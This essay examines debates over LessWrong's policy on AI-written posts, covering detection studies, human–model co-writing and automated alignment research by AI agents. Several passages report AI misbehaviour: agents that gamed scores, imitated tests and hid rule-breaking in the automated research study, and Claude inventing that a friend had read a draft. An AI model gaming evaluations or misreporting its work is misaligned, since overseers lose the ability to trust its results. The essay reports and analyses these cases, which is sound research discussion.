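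The critic also partly changed their mind. A commenter had argued that LessWrong's readers use good writing to find good thinking, and could no longer do so if models made everyone write well. The critic found this more persuasive than the other arguments for the policy, but still wanted a more direct measure of effort, such as the time an author spends on a draft or the number of edits. The site could record both, but someone could inflate them by leaving a draft open or making pointless edits, and they would miss the work of the many people who write elsewhere and paste in the result.

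The critic also thought that exempting authors who need a model to translate their work would make LessWrong's rule look arbitrary, while not exempting them would make it harder for them to take part. The testimony argument leaves room for an exemption, but JustisMills's argument makes one harder to justify, because the reader can't tell whether the original was clear.

A scientist who described their own English as bad made a stronger version of this objection in a comment on JustisMills's essay. They said that most scientific authors are not native speakers, that journals won't accept broken English, and that it makes an intelligent person sound unintelligent. Models have let these authors write almost as fast as in their own language, without begging a colleague for free corrections. The scientist also said that nearly all PhD application letters from non-native speakers now sound alike,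 so their style conveys no information, and a letter in a human voice stands out. Models therefore helped these applicants but also made style useless as a signal, as JustisMills would expect. That loss matters less if style only ever reflected how well applicants knew English, rather than how well they could think.

The critic's last objection was that the rule puts honest people at a disadvantage, because they give up the time a model would save while others use one secretly and write a growing share of the posts. Automatic detection reduces the advantage of cheating but can't remove it. Stafiniak and Claude expect to lose some readers by putting Claude's name on every article, but they consider secret use dishonest and want more people to be open about using models, so that readers learn to tell careful work from careless work.

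### What blind comparisons have found

In a reply to JustisMills, one commenter questioned whether anyone who dislikes machine-written prose can judge it fairly. Bad writing with a chatbot's mannerisms makes such readers surer that chatbots write badly, but when a model's writing is good and has no mannerisms, they assume a person wrote it and learn nothing. The commenter compared them to listeners who were sure that music sounded worse as an mp3 and who assumed they were hearing the uncompressed file whenever they couldn't hear a difference.

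JustisMills accepted that he might not be noticing good machine-written prose, and said that if someone could fool him, both of them would win. He meant his advice for the many authors whose writing fools nobody. Telling them to use a model only if they are good at it wouldn't help, he said, because they think they are. He compared his advice to telling people not to go cave diving, which the few experts can safely ignore. The commenter agreed with the advice and disputed only the claim that attentive readers can always recognize machine-written prose.

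The commenter then had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, review blind tests published in 2025 and 2026. According to this review, most readers recognise machine-written text no better than chance. People who use models heavily or have trained for the task do better, mainly because they know particular signs, not because they find the writing worse. Asking the model to adopt a persona makes its text much harder to recognise. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The summary is second-hand and names no studies, so it shouldn't be relied on without further checking. The finding about heavy users fits the title of a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues, listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, which describes frequent users of ChatGPT for writing as accurate detectors.

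Readers can recognise a model's text without finding it worse. The admissions officers marked down essays they suspected were AI-written, which supports the commenter's concern about bias. But the experts in *IdeaTaste* preferred the human proposals without knowing who or what had written them, and kave disliked the prose of Buck's story before learning of Claude's part in it. So prejudice explains some of the hostility to machine-written text, but probably not all of it.

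None of these tests compares ordinary forum posts written with and without AI from the same ideas. That comparison would be the most useful one here, because university essays and research proposals have different readers and purposes from forum posts.

### Text that a person and a model wrote together

Much of what people write with chatbots falls between human testimony and machine output. A user commenting on Tsvi's essay described a continuum from asking for a single synonym to posting whatever a model returns, with many rounds of joint work in between. The user mentioned that Claude had tightened the comment. Tsvi had partly accepted this point in the essay, writing that the objection to AI-written text weakens the more an author changes a model's text.

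Some work that people write with a model is popular. In the discussion of LessWrong's policy, one reader said that Jan Kulveit's posts had almost always been valuable to them. They found the newer posts, written partly with a model, just as useful and more frequent, although some sentences sounded like an LLM. The reader thought it would be unfair to put these posts in a box that people ignore. Another reader had never found a post worth the time if its author reported moderate help from a model.

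Stafiniak and Claude say they spend several hours developing ideas that Stafiniak, who has a full-time job, brings from years of reading philosophy. They were publishing about one article a day. Claude supplies some of the arguments, examples and citations, and Stafiniak keeps them because they are interesting, even where he would not have written them. The articles are conjectures that neither of them necessarily believes. They say the choice for people in Stafiniak's position is between "AI-written and unwritten".

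This is a good answer to anyone who tells busy people to write everything themselves. It doesn't refute Tsvi, because it confirms that readers can't assume that Stafiniak believes each argument in such an article. In a postscript, Stafiniak and Claude acknowledge that readers can't tell how firmly the human author holds a claim, and they call this a real drawback. Naming Claude as a coauthor warns readers about the problem without solving it, so the two plan to separate the claims they would defend under pressure from those they are trying out. Tsvi would presumably have little objection to an article labelled that way, but might still not want to read it.

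The postscript also contains a small example of false testimony. Claude wrote that a friend had challenged the two of them after reading a draft of the article. Stafiniak added a note in brackets that Claude had jumped to conclusions and that the friend had never seen it. A careful author caught the error, as defenders of joint writing would hope, but only Stafiniak could have done so, because no reader could know what the friend had read.

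### Whether labels would drive research elsewhere

Shortly before the March 2026 policy, the user who had counted manual rejections in LessWrong's log raised a different objection, about alignment research done by models. The user thought that someone guiding Claude Code, a programming agent, could already produce a paper fit for a leading social science journal, and saw no reason why AI safety should be fundamentally different. But the user argued that nobody would spend weeks on such work if the site put the result in the same category as a newcomer's chatbot essay. Authors would have to do good research and then persuade people to read it despite the label, and the people best at the research might not be well-known members whom readers already trusted.

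A moderator replied that the site had no rule against using models for research and that the label would apply only to the writing. Models had probably done much of the work behind a recent study that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had published there, and the moderator expected their share to grow. The moderator also thought a paper like the user's would still need an expert's help.

The main disagreement was about what models could do. The moderator believed that current models couldn't produce alignment research on their own, and certainly not with so little effort that having an expert check the result and either write it up or vouch for it would add significantly to the work. If that changed, people would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules. The moderator also put the chance that such research would come first from AI companies at over 80%, and so was not worried about unknown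 authors struggling to find readers.

The user answered that the reports of automated papers came from academics, not companies. The user also argued that new technology often spreads slowly and unevenly, so a forum that waited until a new era had clearly begun would miss early opportunities. The user would have accepted up to 10% of posts being LLM-written because of what the site might learn, and suggested that trusted members could spend karma to place their work in a better category, or use a special credit that they would lose if they abused it.

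The user's most unusual suggestion was that the rule forbid text the detector flags, rather than text a model wrote. An honest person who automated research so well that it passed as human could then earn karma for it. The user wrote this suggestion in a simple letter-substitution cipher to make it harder for weaker models to find. Honest authors would avoid the label, but the proposal assumes that people who can fool a detector have also done good research.

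### Agents that reduced measurable failures

Five months after the policy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* results directly relevant to this exchange. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying prompts designed to bypass safeguards. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

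Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero instead of the 53% an ordinary average would give. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Scores rose on all ten problems. On each problem, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

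For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents. They could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers submitted each idea once and never saw a score. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. But neglecting a single benchmark was enough to get a zero, and a researcher who saw the result might have fixed it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They conclude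 that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, at a scale people can't match.

Even so, the moderator's statement that models could not do alignment research at all is now out of date. In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor, in 800 hours of work that Anthropic said cost about $18,000. The moderator's statement may have been true in March, since the agents used a later model.

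The moderator was right, at least in these two cases, that such work would come from an AI company, but it may soon come from elsewhere too. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing hardware and the models that checked their work. An independent researcher could afford to repeat this using their published code, and might be the unknown author the LessWrong user had in mind.

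LessWrong's rule would still let that person post, since only a write-up by the agent would need a label. The user's objection therefore applies mainly to people who want to automate the writing as well as the research, and to newcomers, who can't use AI text in a first post.

### Which research this covers

Chen and colleagues chose problems where benchmarks could show whether a method worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why much of alignment research can't be checked this way. They call a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a proof or a piece of code, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge them. Examples include deciding whether good results on honesty tests mean a powerful AI is safe, and combining many studies that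 share the same assumptions.

The agents' success is weak evidence about such tasks, because people had already done much of the difficult judging when they chose the failures and benchmarks. Models also did poorly in *TASTE*, where they had to choose the better of two safety proposals without running anything. Most of the alignment frameworks that newcomers submit to LessWrong are more like those proposals than like an experiment with a score.

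Bowkis and colleagues also give a strong reason not to judge a text by its content alone when the work is fuzzy. Training on human approval makes a model's work look right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Models also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect from a human researcher. In one of their examples, an agent creates a test for scheming, but the file name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because many agents share the same training, their errors are also more alike than those of separate researchers. This is the same problem as in Tsvi's example of Carol, Bob and Eve, with one model in Eve's place.

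Even work with clear scores needs some checking. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the test or hidden that they had broken a rule. A forum reader who sees only the finished write-up can't monitor the work in this way.

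### What evidence could settle

A commenter on Tsvi's essay separated these kinds of text with a thought experiment about two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to any whole number. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can verify the number, so the first post keeps its value even if a model produced it. The accounts are worthless if a model produced them, even if no reader could have told.

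Most LessWrong posts contain both ideas that readers can judge on their merits and claims that rest on the author's word. Buck's story included remarks about being online as a teenager and about the views of people Buck knew. A commenter worried about these remarks until Buck published the original draft, which already contained them word for word. Readers could judge the story's main idea without the draft, but they needed it to know whether to believe the memories.

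Evidence could settle several of the other disputes. Researchers could test whether models explain ideas better by having authors and a model write up the same notes, then measuring what readers learn from each version without telling them who wrote it. They could check whether authors stand behind text a model has edited by picking sentences the model added and asking the authors why they believe them. LessWrong could test whether votes are enough by letting through a small random sample of the posts its software rejects. It could also ask researchers who use agents where they publish and why, to find out whether labels are driving them away.

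People disagree about what LessWrong is for, and better evidence would not settle that. One commenter wants to judge claims without regard to who makes them, and would let models have accounts and earn or lose karma like anyone else. That would give readers a track record to consult, though a model's successor might not deserve the same trust. Tsvi wants to see how other people think, including their mistakes and unfinished ideas, so that they can develop new ideas together. In a note under the essay, Tsvi explained that it was mainly about human discourse and that LLMs were just the easiest contrast.

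Writing also benefits the writer. Tsvi finds that writing always produces new thoughts, and compares posting a model's text to generating a video of yourself exercising. If the site exists partly to make its members better at reasoning, that is a reason to have them write their own posts even when a model could write better ones.
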